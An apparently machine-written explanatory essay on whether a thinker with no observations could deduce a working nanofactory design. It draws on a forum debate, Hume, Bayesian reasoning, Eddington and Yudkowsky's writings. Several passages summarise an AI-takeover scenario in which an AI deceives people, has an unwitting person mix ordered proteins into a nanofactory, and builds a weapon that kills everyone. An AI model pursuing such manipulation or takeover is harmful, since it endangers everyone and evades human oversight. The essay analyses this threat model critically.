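# Could a sealed-off thinker derive working nanotechnology from first principles? The limits of pure deduction

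## The man in the cave and the question it raises

Philosophers who study knowledge, a field called epistemology, have long asked how much people can find out by reasoning alone and how much they can learn only from experience. One modern version of the question is about engineering. Suppose a *sealed-off thinker* can reason for as long as it likes but receives no new observations. Could it design a complicated machine, such as an atomic bomb, that would work when somebody built it? The question came up in arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because in some forecasts an AI invents new machines with little or no laboratory work. The thinker need not be a computer, though, and the version below uses a caveman.

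### The exchange on the forum

*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* (Deogin, 2022), the script of a talk about threats to human survival, appeared in November 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. In the comments, two readers argued about whether an AI could kill everybody on Earth at once. A computational physicist who posts as titotal thought such an ambitious plan would go wrong somewhere, since the AI would have to get it right the first time with very little testing. Greg Colbourn thought this underestimated a mind as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's. Titotal replied that humans did come to dominate the world, but only after tens of thousands of years and an enormous number of experiments and mistakes. Colbourn asked whether titotal had allowed for thinking speed, since an AI that took over enough of the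 world's computers could do tens of thousands of years of thinking in a few hours.

In an answer on 24 November, titotal introduced the caveman to argue that the amount of thinking doesn't matter, because knowledge and technology require experimentation. If a prehistoric immortal were locked in a cave for fifty thousand years, titotal wrote, "they would not come out with the ability to build a nuke".

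Two days later Colbourn gave the man an internet connection. If he lived through his fifty thousand years in a virtual world while five hours passed outside (a speed-up of nearly ninety million times), he "totally could build a nuke". titotal agreed, but replied that an ordinary person with the internet could too, since other people have already built them. Nobody has yet made a nanofactory, a machine that would build things molecule by molecule, so an AI trying to design one is much more like the man with no connection. That man can look at the rocks and remember the night sky, and titotal allowed that with enough time he could probably deduce quite a lot. But he can't do the experiments that would give him the information he needs for a bomb.

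Colbourn had two replies. Evolution has already produced nanotechnology many times over, in living things, so the task can't demand perfection. And an AI on the internet is nowhere near a cave: it has a vast array of sensors, it can run tests in parallel, and it can talk to hundreds of thousands of people at once. On the first point titotal drew a distinction. The demand for perfection applied to a whole chain of inventions, in which a protein mixture makes a nanofactory and the nanofactory makes a weapon that kills everyone, and inventing nanotechnology is only part of that. (The chain comes from *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. There an AI emails DNA sequences to firms that send back proteins, and persuades some unwitting person to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a first crude nanofactory that builds the real machinery.)

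But titotal also rejected outright the idea that the man in the cave could make nanotechnology of any kind. A huge number of possible worlds contain a cave, and the man can't tell from inside which one he lives in. He can't work out the periodic table, because he can't get at most of its elements with what he has in the cave. In titotal's picture, he leaves the cave with a brilliant plan for nanobots made of "byzantium" and "corillium", and learns that Earth has neither. His reasoning might contain no mistakes, but it would describe a world other than ours.

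titotal then asked four questions. Could the man, after a million years of thought, produce a blueprint for an atomic bomb that somebody could build without modification? Could he produce the plan for the whole chain from protein mixture to weapon? Could an AI that sees only a snapshot of the internet produce that plan? Could an AI with full access do so within years or decades? titotal answered no, no, no and almost certainly no. Colbourn answered yes, yes, maybe and yes, but only after giving the caveman the internet again. So titotal repeated the first two questions without the internet, leaving the man his million years but only his memories of hunting and gathering to work from. "That would obviously be no for both", Colbourn wrote, adding that it wasn't relevant, because a real AI would have the internet or soon get it.

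So the two of them agree about the cave, though this is easy to miss because the thread then runs on for days about whether anyone could keep an AI offline. Their quarrel is over whether the cave is a fair picture of the AI's position. Their agreement doesn't make them right, and other writers have believed that thought can do much more with very little information.

### What a nanofactory would do

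A nanofactory is a proposed machine that would build products, including copies of itself, by placing atoms or molecules under precise control. *What is a Nanofactory?*, by the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of researchers whose long-term goal was to build one, describes a machine that might fit on a desk. It would need electricity, cooling and a simple gas such as propane or acetylene, and would make objects from diamond and similarly stiff materials with each atom in its intended place. The basic operation is *mechanosynthesis*, making chemical bonds by pressing reactive molecules together at chosen positions. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who worked out much of the theory, compares the machine to a 3D printer that runs from data files, according to *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a June 2015 overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a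 Primitive Nanofactory*, calculates that a single tiny builder placing a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to make a gram of anything. Phoenix's factory therefore has a huge number of builders working in parallel, each making a block about 200 nanometres across, and larger machinery that joins the blocks eight at a time into progressively larger ones.

Nobody has built a nanofactory, and in 2015 GiveWell found no scientific consensus on whether one is possible even in principle. Laboratories have carried out some of the individual steps. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, May 2026) reports placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen spots on a silicon surface, four degrees above absolute zero. The basic step succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts, and one pattern, an X, contains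 eighteen carbon atoms. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), which covers adding and removing atoms with the same kind of molecular tools, calls such methods a prerequisite for eventual atomically precise products.

### Deduction, induction and first principles

Both commenters talk about what the man could "deduce". *Deduction* is inference whose conclusion must be true if its premises are true. For example, if the last bus leaves at eleven and it's now midnight, the last bus has gone. *Induction* is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, and its conclusion can be false even when its premises are true. Milk left out overnight in this kitchen has always soured, so we expect tonight's to sour too, but it might not if the night is freezing. Something is knowable *a priori* if one can know it without evidence from experience. For example, we can know that at least two of any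 thirteen people have birthdays in the same month without asking any of them.

In physics, to derive something from *first principles* is to start from the basic laws of physics instead of from measurements of the thing in question. For example, a person can find out how long a stone takes to reach the bottom of a dry well by dropping one and counting, or they can calculate it. If the depth is $h$ and the acceleration due to gravity is $g$, the time is $t=\sqrt{2h/g}$, which is about two seconds for a well twenty metres deep.

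For the man in the cave, deriving something "from first principles" is very different from knowing it "a priori". The step from the formula to the two seconds is deduction, but the law behind the formula came from induction over a great many falling objects, and somebody had to measure $g$ and the depth of the well. A thinker who derives things from first principles must therefore have already got the principles from somewhere. An AI that has read a physics textbook has them, but the man in the cave would have to find them before he could derive anything from them.

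### An idea, a possibility argument and a working design

The man might leave the cave with one of three things. The first is an idea, a rough notion of what a device would do and how, such as "build things by putting the atoms where you want them." Somebody could have that idea on very little evidence. The second is a possibility argument, which is a case that the laws of nature allow such a device, perhaps with estimates of how fast or how strong it could be. The third is a *working design*, meaning instructions complete and accurate enough that the device functions when built. A good bread recipe is a working design, since a stranger with flour, yeast and an oven can follow it and get a loaf. Most recipes took some failed loaves to develop. A *first-try design* is a working design with no earlier versions that anybody built and tested, and Yudkowsky's AI would need one.

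Phoenix's paper shows how far a possibility argument can go without becoming a working design. It covers the factory's power, cooling and layout, the damage that background radiation would do to its parts, and the time the factory would take to copy itself. It doesn't cover the small builder that does the chemistry. Phoenix assumes that somebody has one, but says that no complete design for it exists, nor even a complete set of its parameters. Even with the builder, Phoenix expects debugging and redesign on the way to a full-sized factory, and declines to say how long that would take.

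Some of the forum argument comes from treating these as the same. Colbourn asked whether titotal thought humanity was near the upper limit of possible technology. titotal said no, and that this had never been the point. Yudkowsky also bases his scenario on detailed analysis of what nanotechnology should at a minimum be able to do. That analysis is about what is possible, but the AI in the scenario needs a working design. Colbourn's remark about evolution is harder to classify. Living cells are better proof than any calculation that molecular machinery of some kind can exist, and someone with a microscope and a biochemistry library could also use them as a model to copy. The man in the cave can't, because he has no way to see the cells in his own body.

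### Four degrees of isolation

The man's chances depend on what he starts with, which keeps changing through the thread. The table separates four degrees of isolation and lists them alongside the figures in the exchange and the answers titotal and Colbourn gave.

| Degree of isolation | Figure in the exchange | titotal | Colbourn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No observations | An AI built for mathematics that knows nothing of the outside world | Not asked | Not asked |
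| A few observations | The man in the cave | No to the bomb, no to the chain | No to both |
| A full library, no experiments | An AI with a snapshot of the internet | No to the chain | Maybe |
| A library and a few experiments | An AI with full internet access | Almost certainly no to the chain | Yes |

The mathematical AI comes from a late comment in which titotal called it very similar to the man in the cave. It is worse off than the man, who has his rocks, his night sky and his memories. How much a very able mind could infer from so little is a separate question (one writer claims it could get a long way towards the laws of gravity from a few video frames of a falling apple). Someone with a full library can read everything that anybody has recorded but can't make new observations or run experiments. People who think the library would be enough sometimes imagine a team that reads it all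 and thinks for a billion years.

The match in the bottom row is loose. Yudkowsky's AI, which has read everything and gets a beaker of proteins, fits it well. Colbourn's AI goes further. It can watch camera feeds and write to laboratory workers all over the world, so it isn't sealed off in any useful sense. titotal conceded that something able to run experiments in a nanotechnology laboratory could probably build nanotechnology eventually. Both sides therefore agree that the man in the cave fails, and more or less agree that a patient thinker with a laboratory succeeds, but they dispute the cases in between.

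The cave illustrates titotal's claim that if a machine is new enough, the facts its designer needs are missing from written records too. An AI that had read everything would know far more than a caveman, but on titotal's view it would be no better off when designing that machine. Colbourn disagrees, and thinks there is more than enough online for an AI to reverse engineer whatever it needed. Which of them is right depends on what the existing records contain, and the comparison with a caveman doesn't settle that.

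### What immortality does and doesn't remove

Colbourn suggested that a sufficiently intelligent mind could get round the difficulties, but titotal replied that however clever or fast it was, it would still face unknown factors, assumptions in its reasoning, and calculations too large to carry out. The stone in the well illustrates all three on a small scale. Somebody who doesn't know the well's depth can't work out how long the stone takes to fall, however well they understand physics. The formula also ignores the air, which is a fair assumption for a stone but a bad one for a feather, and the usual way to find out how bad is to drop a feather. For a dead leaf, an exact answer requires calculating the motion of all the air it stirs up as it flutters down, which is a vast amount of arithmetic for such a small question.

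In Deogin's thread, titotal added that these difficulties are intertwined. An exact quantum-mechanical calculation for a crystal would take more computing time than is available in the universe, so physicists use an approximation. An approximation assumes that certain things can safely be left out, and titotal wrote that the only way to check this is to compare the result with experimental data, which the man lacks. "Only" is a bit strong, because mathematicians can sometimes prove a limit on an approximation's error without any experiment. But few of the approximations that physicists use on real materials have such a proof.

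Immortality only removes the man's limits of time. He can check each derivation a thousand times and work through every hypothesis he can think of. But if two hypotheses make the same predictions about everything he has ever seen, he still won't be able to tell which is true after a million years. He can discard assumptions that contradict each other, but the consistent set that remains may still be false of the world outside.

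Extra time helps most with calculation, because the man can finish a sum that takes a million years. He is still limited by storage, since his intermediate results have to fit in his memory and on the cave walls. Colbourn's answer to the large calculations was that intelligent minds can collapse them with "leaps of insight". A good idea can replace an enormous search, and patience is no substitute for it. But having that idea depends on the man's ability, not on how much time he has. It also requires a shortcut to exist, and some problems may not have one.

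## Reasoning with no observations at all

The strictest of the four cases is a thinker with no observations, such as titotal's mathematical AI. Philosophers argued about a similar thinker long before computers existed.

### Hume's Adam

In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, which appeared in 1748, the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagines Adam at the start of his life. Adam's reason is already perfect, but nothing has happened to him yet. Hume claims that Adam could not have worked out, from the fact that water is clear and runs, that it would drown him. Nor could he have worked out from the light and warmth of a fire that it would burn him up. The argument has four premises:

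1. Whatever we believe about things we neither perceive nor remember, we believe because of some cause or effect. A man who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people have been there, since people make watches.
2. A cause and its effect are separate events, so nobody can find the effect by examining the cause, however closely. Nothing in the motion of one billiard ball even hints at motion in a second.
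3. We can imagine many different effects of the same cause without contradicting ourselves. When one ball hits another, both might stop dead, or the first might bounce straight back or fly off sideways.
4. Pure reasoning can prove a thing false only by finding a contradiction in it.

The last two premises imply that Adam can't work out by reasoning which of the imaginable effects will follow. The second implies that he can't find out by staring at the water either. So he has to wait and see what water does, and until then, by the first premise, he knows nothing about the world beyond what is in front of him.

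Hume applies this to machines as well. A small force can raise a great weight if a machine makes the force move fast enough, and geometry gives the right dimensions for every part of the machine. But people discovered the underlying law of motion by experience, and Hume says that "all the abstract reasonings in the world" could never have brought them a step closer to it. A sealed-off designer who knew the geometry would therefore still lack the law.

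A modern reader may doubt the second premise because Adam sees only the surface of the water. If he knew that his lungs take oxygen from the air and can't get enough of it from water, he could deduce that he would drown. But chemists and physiologists learned those facts by experiment. Chemistry explains what water does in terms of molecules, and somebody then has to find out what molecules do. Hume expected this, since he thought reason could at most trace many particular effects back to a few general causes, and could not then explain those causes.

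The third premise has a gap, because people can seem to imagine impossible things, such as a largest prime number, until a proof shows them the contradiction. Perhaps every world except ours contains a contradiction that nobody has noticed. Hume doesn't rule this out, and some physicists have hoped for something like it.

Hume also concludes, more famously, that even after long experience we can't prove that the future will resemble the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents this as a dilemma in which neither of the two possible kinds of argument succeeds. But a physicist with a laboratory has this problem too, so it doesn't explain why the man in the cave is worse off. Only the argument about Adam explains that, and the man in the cave can observe even less than Adam, who can at least see the water.

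### Why thinking adds no information about the world

The modern version of the argument uses probability. A reasoner's *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to hypotheses before seeing any evidence, and its *posterior* is the set it should hold afterwards. Bayes's theorem connects the two. For a hypothesis $h$ and evidence $e$,

$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

A thinker without observations can use as $e$ only statements that would be true whatever the world was like, such as "seven is prime". For these statements, $P(e\mid h)$ and $P(e)$ are both 1, so the posterior equals the prior no matter how long the thinker reasons.

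A theorem called the data processing inequality makes the same point in terms of information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give it as

$$I(Y;W)\le I(X;W)$$

Here $W$ is the part of the world in question, $X$ is the data somebody has collected about it, and $Y$ is anything they produce from $X$. The symbol $I$ stands for *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With no data, the right-hand side is zero, and since mutual information is never negative, the left-hand side must be zero too. The theorem holds for every procedure that turns $X$ into $Y$, however clever or slow, including ones that make random guesses.

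Suppose a machine's design depends on thirty quantities, such as melting points and the strengths of chemical bonds. As far as the thinker knows, each could have any of ten values independently of the others, and the machine works only if the design has all thirty right. The thinker could write a perfect design for each of the $10^{30}$ combinations, but it couldn't tell which one to build. To find out, it would need about 100 bits of information ($\log_2 10^{30} \approx 99.7$), and it can't get any of them by thought alone.

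Somebody with instruments needs only thirty measurements, each worth about 3.3 bits. (Building whole machines to see whether they run would be a terrible way to get the same information, since each failure rules out a single combination.)

The example unrealistically treats the quantities as independent. If known laws determine twenty of the thirty from the other ten, only $10^{10}$ combinations remain, or about 33 bits. Physicists avoid a lot of measuring this way, but the thinker has no way to find out which laws hold in this world. If the links were purely mathematical, it could discover them, but then there would have been fewer than $10^{30}$ possibilities to begin with.

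### The scandal of deduction

This argument seems to prove too much, because mathematicians also reason without making observations, and they plainly learn things. *The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) quotes several philosophers on the puzzle. Carl Hempel wrote in 1945 that deduction never goes "by one iota" beyond the information in its starting assumptions, and that a theorem can be new to us only psychologically. Michael Dummett thought this was obviously nonsense if it meant that anyone who accepts a theory's axioms already knows all its theorems. Jaakko Hintikka called the problem a "scandal of deduction". A clever first-year student who is told that logic gives no factual information will ask what new information it does give. Hintikka thought there had to be an answer, because otherwise logic and mathematics would have no point.

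Hintikka himself answered by distinguishing two kinds of information. *Depth information* is everything the premises rule out, whether or not anyone has noticed. Deduction never increases it, and no general method can calculate it. *Surface information* can always be calculated, and some deductions increase it. D'Agostino and Floridi object that on Hintikka's account the simplest kind of logic, which deals only with "and", "or", "not" and "if", is completely uninformative. Yet problems in that logic can probably become too hard for any practical method. They suggest grading a deduction by the suppositions it needs. Say a rope is either wet or frayed, and would break in either case. To conclude that it will break, one supposes that it's wet, then supposes that it's frayed, although the premises assert neither. The work grows quickly when a proof needs suppositions inside other suppositions.

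Finzi and colleagues come to a similar view from computer science. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. It reached superhuman strength, and what it learned takes up megabytes, though a short program can state the rules and the learning method. By the usual measures of information, AlphaZero gained almost nothing, because those measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who would see every consequence of the rules at once. An observer with limited computing power gains a great deal, so Finzi and colleagues define information relative to how much computing the observer can do.

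In a million years, the thinker can prove as much mathematics as its memory can hold, and a computer could check the proofs without any experiments. It can also derive statements of the form "if the laws are these and the constants are those, then this machine works". With these already worked out, it would need little time to get from its first good measurements to a design. But the thinker doesn't have the rules of physics, whereas AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of chess, which completely define the game.

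### Kant and the geometry of space

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought Hume had left out a kind of knowledge. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argued that we can know some things about the world without evidence from it, because they describe how our minds organise any experience we could have. One of his examples was Euclid's geometry. On his view, we can be sure that the angles of every physical triangle we'll ever meet add up to 180 degrees. If he was right, a human thinker has some knowledge of physical space before observing anything.

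In the nineteenth century, mathematicians worked out geometries in which the angles of a triangle add up to more or less than 180 degrees. These turned out to be as consistent as Euclid's, so mathematicians could no longer use consistency to decide which geometry describes the space we live in. In Einstein's general theory of relativity, from 1915, mass curves space and time, so the angles of a triangle formed by three rays of light around the Sun add up to very slightly more than 180 degrees. The theory also implies that starlight passing the edge of the Sun bends by about 1.75 seconds of arc, twice the figure from Newton's theory. *On Arthur Eddington's Theory of Everything* (Kragh, 2015) recounts how Arthur Eddington and Frank Dyson confirmed the bending in 1919.

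Euclid's geometry is still accurate enough for a carpenter, but nobody could have known by thought alone how accurate it is, or where it stops being accurate enough. The thinker can still derive its theorems a priori as conditionals, such as "if Euclid's axioms hold, then the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees". Some of Kant's defenders reply that physicists need some framework of principles before a measurement can mean anything. They may be right, but physicists replaced Euclid's geometry in that framework because of what they observed, and the thinker couldn't have known that it needed replacing.

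### Eddington and the number 137

Eddington helped to confirm relativity by observation, but he spent his last fifteen years trying to show that the laws of physics could be deduced without observation. He thought these laws reflect the way human minds handle experience, so someone who understood the mind could deduce them. In 1936 he wrote that an intelligence that knew nothing of our universe, but knew the system of thought by which humans interpret their senses, would arrive at all the physics we have learned by experiment. He said it would deduce the existence and properties of radium, "but not the dimensions of the earth".

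His best-known attempt concerned the fine-structure constant, a number without units that measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. Eddington worked with its inverse, which he thought had to be a whole number. Starting from his own version of an equation for the electron by the physicist Paul Dirac, he calculated in 1929 that

$$16+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 16\times(16-1)=136$$

Arthur Eddington first calculated that the inverse of the fine-structure constant was 136, the number of independent entries in a symmetrical table with sixteen rows and sixteen columns. Experiments kept giving about 137. Eddington at first wrote that he couldn't persuade himself that the fault lay with the theory, but he soon found a reason to add one, related to the fact that one elementary particle is indistinguishable from another. He then said he had obtained 137 "by pure deduction" and kept to that value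 for the rest of his life. The measured value is about 137.036.

Eddington's reasoning gave 136, and he looked for a mistake because other people had measured a different value. A sealed-off thinker who reasoned the same way would still believe the answer was 136.

Another of his results makes it even more likely that the measurements influenced his deductions. Kragh reproduces a table of constants that Eddington calculated, next to the values observed in the 1940s. They agree very closely throughout, including for the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. Eddington calculated 572 (in kilometres per second per megaparsec) and astronomers had measured 560. Modern measurements are near 70, so both figures were about eight times too high, and a correct deduction from first principles should have disagreed with the astronomers of the time.

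Even if Eddington's numbers had been right, he wouldn't have got them without observations. *Eddington, Physics and Philosophy*, an early critique, points out that he started from relativity and quantum theory, which rest on induction, so his conclusions could be no more certain than those theories. Durham (2006), in *Sir Arthur Eddington and the Foundations of Modern Physics*, finds that Eddington's final book assumes the fine-structure constant as a first principle rather than deriving it. Most physicists of the time ignored the theory. Wolfgang Pauli called it "romantic poetry, not physics" in a letter. *Oscar Klein and Gauge Theory* reports that at a 1938 conference in Poland, the younger physicists chose Hendrik Kramers to answer Eddington, and Kramers said the talk seemed to be about some other quantum theory. Eddington himself was inconsistent about the role of observation. According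 to MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics, he gave the number of protons in the universe to all eighty digits but also called observation the "supreme Court of Appeal" for physics.

Other people have found formulas for the constant since then. Physics Today's *A mathematician's version of the fine-structure constant* (1971) reported one, made only of π and whole numbers raised to simple powers, that agreed with the measured value to half a part in a million. Any one such formula has roughly a one in a million chance of coming that close by luck, but there are far more than a million to try. Somebody can search until one fits, but only if they already know the measured value, which the thinker does not.

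None of this rules out deriving the constant from a deeper theory. But a thinker with no observations would have reason to believe that theory only if mathematics permitted no other. Some of Eddington's contemporaries hoped for this. Kragh quotes a 1939 lecture in which Dirac suggested that a person with complete knowledge of mathematics could deduce every event in history, even the most trivial. The astrophysicist E. Arthur Milne thought the theorems of physics needed only to be free from contradictions.

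Consistency alone cannot tell a thinker which world it lives in, as some toy worlds that Finzi and colleagues use in their experiments show. Each world is a row of cells, and each cell is either on or off. At every tick, a cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule must specify the next state for each, so there are $2^8=256$ rules. Some of these worlds repeat themselves, others look random, and a few contain complicated structures that are partly predictable. All 256 are consistent. A thinker that knew only that it lived in one of them could study them for ever without finding out which. Two successive rows would be enough to identify the rule, as long as the first contained all eight patterns.

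Someone might still show that our laws are the only ones possible for a world as rich as ours, but the thinker couldn't use that result to deduce its world's laws because it doesn't know how rich its world is.

### Preferring simple worlds

Perhaps the thinker could do better by favoring simple worlds than by treating all possible worlds alike. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that does this, based on *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. The prior gives a string with complexity $K$ a probability of roughly $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit halves the probability, and ten make the string about a thousand times less likely. If the thinker describes each world as a long string of data, the prior ranks worlds by simplicity.

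The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Finzi and colleagues give the standard result that changing the language changes that length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string. This hardly matters to someone with a lot of data, which soon outweighs the fixed amount. With no data, the choice of language can decide the whole ranking. titotal's man in the cave could pick a language in which a world of byzantium and corillium has a very short program.

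Even if everyone agreed on a sensible language, the simplest worlds would be extremely dull, such as one where nothing ever happens. Our world is more complex, but nobody knows by how much. If its shortest program were a thousand bits long, its prior probability would be about $2^{-1000}$, and the thinker would have no reason to pick it over the huge number of other worlds with programs of that length. A preference for simplicity can also mislead because, other things being equal, it favours a constant of exactly 137 over one of 137.036 followed by more digits.

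No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, but an immortal thinker can get closer to the right ranking by running more programs for longer. Even the exact ranking would give it only a prior. Solomonoff meant his prior for predicting how a sequence continues after seeing its beginning, and it does this very well because it gives the most weight to the simplest hypotheses that fit the observations.

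### The thinker's own existence as evidence

Even with no observations, the thinker knows that the world contains it, which rules out many possible worlds. It can exclude any world where nothing lasts long enough to store a memory, where the laws change from moment to moment, or where there is no usable energy. It can learn more if it can examine its own workings. A computer that could inspect its own circuits might measure how often they make errors and guess something about the temperature. It could also learn about its builders from the choices they made.

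This is a good objection to the idea of a thinker without any data, and it has a precedent in physics. In 1953 the astronomer Fred Hoyle reasoned that stars couldn't have made as much carbon as there is unless the carbon nucleus had an excited state at a particular energy. Experimenters in California looked and found it. People are partly made of carbon, so in a sense Hoyle predicted a fact of nuclear physics from our existence. But he also had the measured masses of the nuclei involved and a theory of what goes on in stars, and without them he could have inferred nothing about carbon from his own existence.

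The data processing inequality still applies, but $X$ now includes whatever the thinker can observe about itself. It is hard to say how much information that adds. Suppose it rules out all but one in a million of the possible worlds, which is about 20 bits. Even if all 20 bits concerned the thirty quantities in the earlier example, about 80 more would be missing and $10^{24}$ combinations would remain. In practice, most of the bits would be about something else. The same program can run on silicon chips or mechanical relays, and a mind that observes only its own thoughts can't tell which it is running on. It learns that the world can support computation, but very little about the materials in it.

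A human thinker carries far more than 20 bits of information. Human DNA has about three billion letters, which evolution has tested against the real world. Eddington's imaginary intelligence relied on something similar, since it knew how human minds work. But people can't read their own DNA by thinking. They can notice their instincts, though these concern things like falling and solid objects, not uranium. An AI trained on human writing belongs with the thinkers that have a library, because what it learned in training came from other people's observations.

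Yudkowsky is probably the best-known optimist about how much can be learned from small amounts of data. He thinks a superintelligence could get surprisingly far from a few frames of video, but he agrees that it would need some data. He has compared forming beliefs without looking to sitting in a bedroom with one's eyes shut and drawing a map of the city, when an accurate map requires walking through the streets.

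Yudkowsky also has an argument from physics. Someone who knew the position and speed of every molecule in a jar of lukewarm gas could let the fast ones through a tiny door, keep the slow ones back, and run an engine on the temperature difference. If people could get that knowledge just by thinking, they could get free work out of the gas, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. So they have to interact with the gas to know about it. Yudkowsky told Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that Bayes's theorem is "a kind of Second Law of Thermodynamics for cognition". The argument is about the state of a particular jar of gas, and it's less clear how it would apply to the laws of nature, but the data processing inequality covers those as well. Yudkowsky makes an exception for logical truths, as Hume did for geometry.

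## How far a few observations can be stretched

The man in the cave has at least watched stones fall, and he remembers the night sky. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with an essay in the middle, makes the best-known argument that a mind could deduce a great deal from so few observations.

### A message in the stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand has Einstein's ability. One day the stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of 256, one star each second. Astronomers record the changes as a string of bits, which stops after seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits. Each group of 32 bits resembles its neighbours, and the string nearly repeats itself every 16,384 bits, so people lay it out as a grid of 512 by 256 cells of 32 bits each. After years of work, two theories remain. Either the grid is a flat picture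 of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it's a set of cells that change according to a fixed rule.

Ten years later a second grid arrives. It looks like the first with some objects slightly moved, which rules out the theory about cells. Physicists learn from the third grid how the objects speed up and slow down, and they have to correct their equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. They come to believe that they live in a simulation, and that the grids are frames of video from the rather slow-witted aliens outside it.

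The humans, who stand for an AI, eventually take over the world of the aliens, who stand for us. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans. Before building anything there, the humans get onto the aliens' internet and read a handful of physics papers. They then follow much the same plan as the AI in *AGI Ruin*, with alien laboratories making the proteins. So even in the story, the video leads only to a theory of physics, and the working design comes later, with help from the aliens' papers and laboratories.

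Yudkowsky concludes that humans, Einstein included, use evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still rank Newton's theory higher, but it would be directly considering general relativity. It might even think of the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed how a blade of grass bends.

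He accepts that finite data limits what anyone can learn. On average, a new bit rules out at most half of the remaining probability, a repeated message adds nothing, and a bit with no correlation to some quantity carries no information about it. But he thinks this limit, which he illustrates with Solomonoff's prior, is far above anything humans achieve.

A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, has gone further, arguing that almost any video a few minutes long would be enough to derive Newtonian physics, and probably relativity and quantum physics too, because the laws are short. Given unlimited computing power, a program that simulates general relativity would need fewer than 500 lines, or a few thousand bits. One uncompressed high-definition frame has about 50 million bits, around ten thousand times as many. If every bit in the frame helped distinguish between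 theories of gravity, one frame would be far more than enough.

### What a falling apple shows

In April 2023 titotal published a long reply arguing that hardly any of those bits relate to gravity. titotal took Yudkowsky to mean that three frames would put Newton's theory near the top of the list, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would give general relativity a decent probability.

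The reply concedes that the first few frames carry a lot of information. A single frame already rules out a huge number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between the first and second frames, the marks near its middle shift more than those near its edge, and some marks vanish on one side while new ones appear on the other. A good enough thinker could infer from this that the red patch is a solid three-dimensional object. With the third frame, it can start to consider acceleration.

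After that, each frame adds less. A webcam that takes thirty pictures a second captures its third frame when the apple has fallen about two centimetres. Some constant acceleration fits any three positions at equal intervals, so the thinker needs a fourth frame even to test whether the acceleration is constant. Once it is fairly sure of that, further frames mostly repeat what it knows. Taking four times as many pictures of the same fall with a faster camera only halves the uncertainty in the acceleration, a gain of one bit, if the errors are independent. titotal compares this to taking a photograph with the lens cap on, where a 400-megapixel camera is no better than a toy one.

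The thinker also has to explain the acceleration. Newton's explanation was that every mass attracts every other, with a force

$$F=\frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $r$ is the distance between the masses and $G$ is a constant. But the camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up. The ground might exert the same pull on everything, or the pull might depend on some unseen property, like electric charge. Or perhaps things simply accelerate unless something stops them. titotal thinks a preference for simple theories would favour any of these over Newton's, which requires an object outside the picture some $10^{25}$ times heavier than the apple, with its centre millions of metres away. That seems a bit harsh, since any sensible thinker would suspect that the world is bigger than the picture.

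Even if the thinker guesses that masses attract each other, it can't tell from the video how the force depends on distance. Under Newton's law, the acceleration grows by about three parts in ten million during a fall of one metre. If the force weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square, the apple would end up less than 30 nanometres lower. One webcam pixel covers roughly a millimetre, which is over thirty thousand times as much. Some commenters replied that an inverse-square law is the natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads out evenly is diluted over a sphere whose area grows with the square of its radius. titotal agreed that the guess was worth considering, but the video contains no sign that the force varies with distance at all.

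### Two apples and a breeze

A video of two apples might seem more useful, as Newton's theory implies that they attract each other. In fact they fall side by side and don't visibly approach, which looks like evidence against the theory. Suppose each apple weighs 0.1 kg and their centres are half a metre apart. The force between them is

$$F=\frac{6.67\times10^{-11}\times0.1\times0.1}{0.5^2}\approx2.7\times10^{-12}\ \text{newtons}$$

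and dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about $2.7\times10^{-11}$ metres per second squared. titotal gave the acceleration as $2\times10^{-12}$, less than a tenth of the right figure, apparently because the post left out the division by 0.1. In ten seconds each apple would therefore move about 1.3 nanometres (the post has a tenth of a nanometre). If nothing else acted on them, and we treat them as points, they would meet after

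$$t=\frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\frac{r^3}{2G(m_1+m_2)}}\approx 107{,}000\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 30 hours, whereas the post has five days.

The corrections don't change the conclusion. A movement of 1.3 nanometres is still nearly a million times too small for the webcam to detect, and titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, which is seven billion times the force between the apples. Averaging over a vast number of videos wouldn't help much, because two apples side by side alter the flow of air around them, perhaps in a way that draws them together, and this error would be in every video. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798, he used balls of about 160 kg, a delicate balance hung from a wire, and an enclosure to keep out draughts, none of which would be present in an ordinary video of apples.

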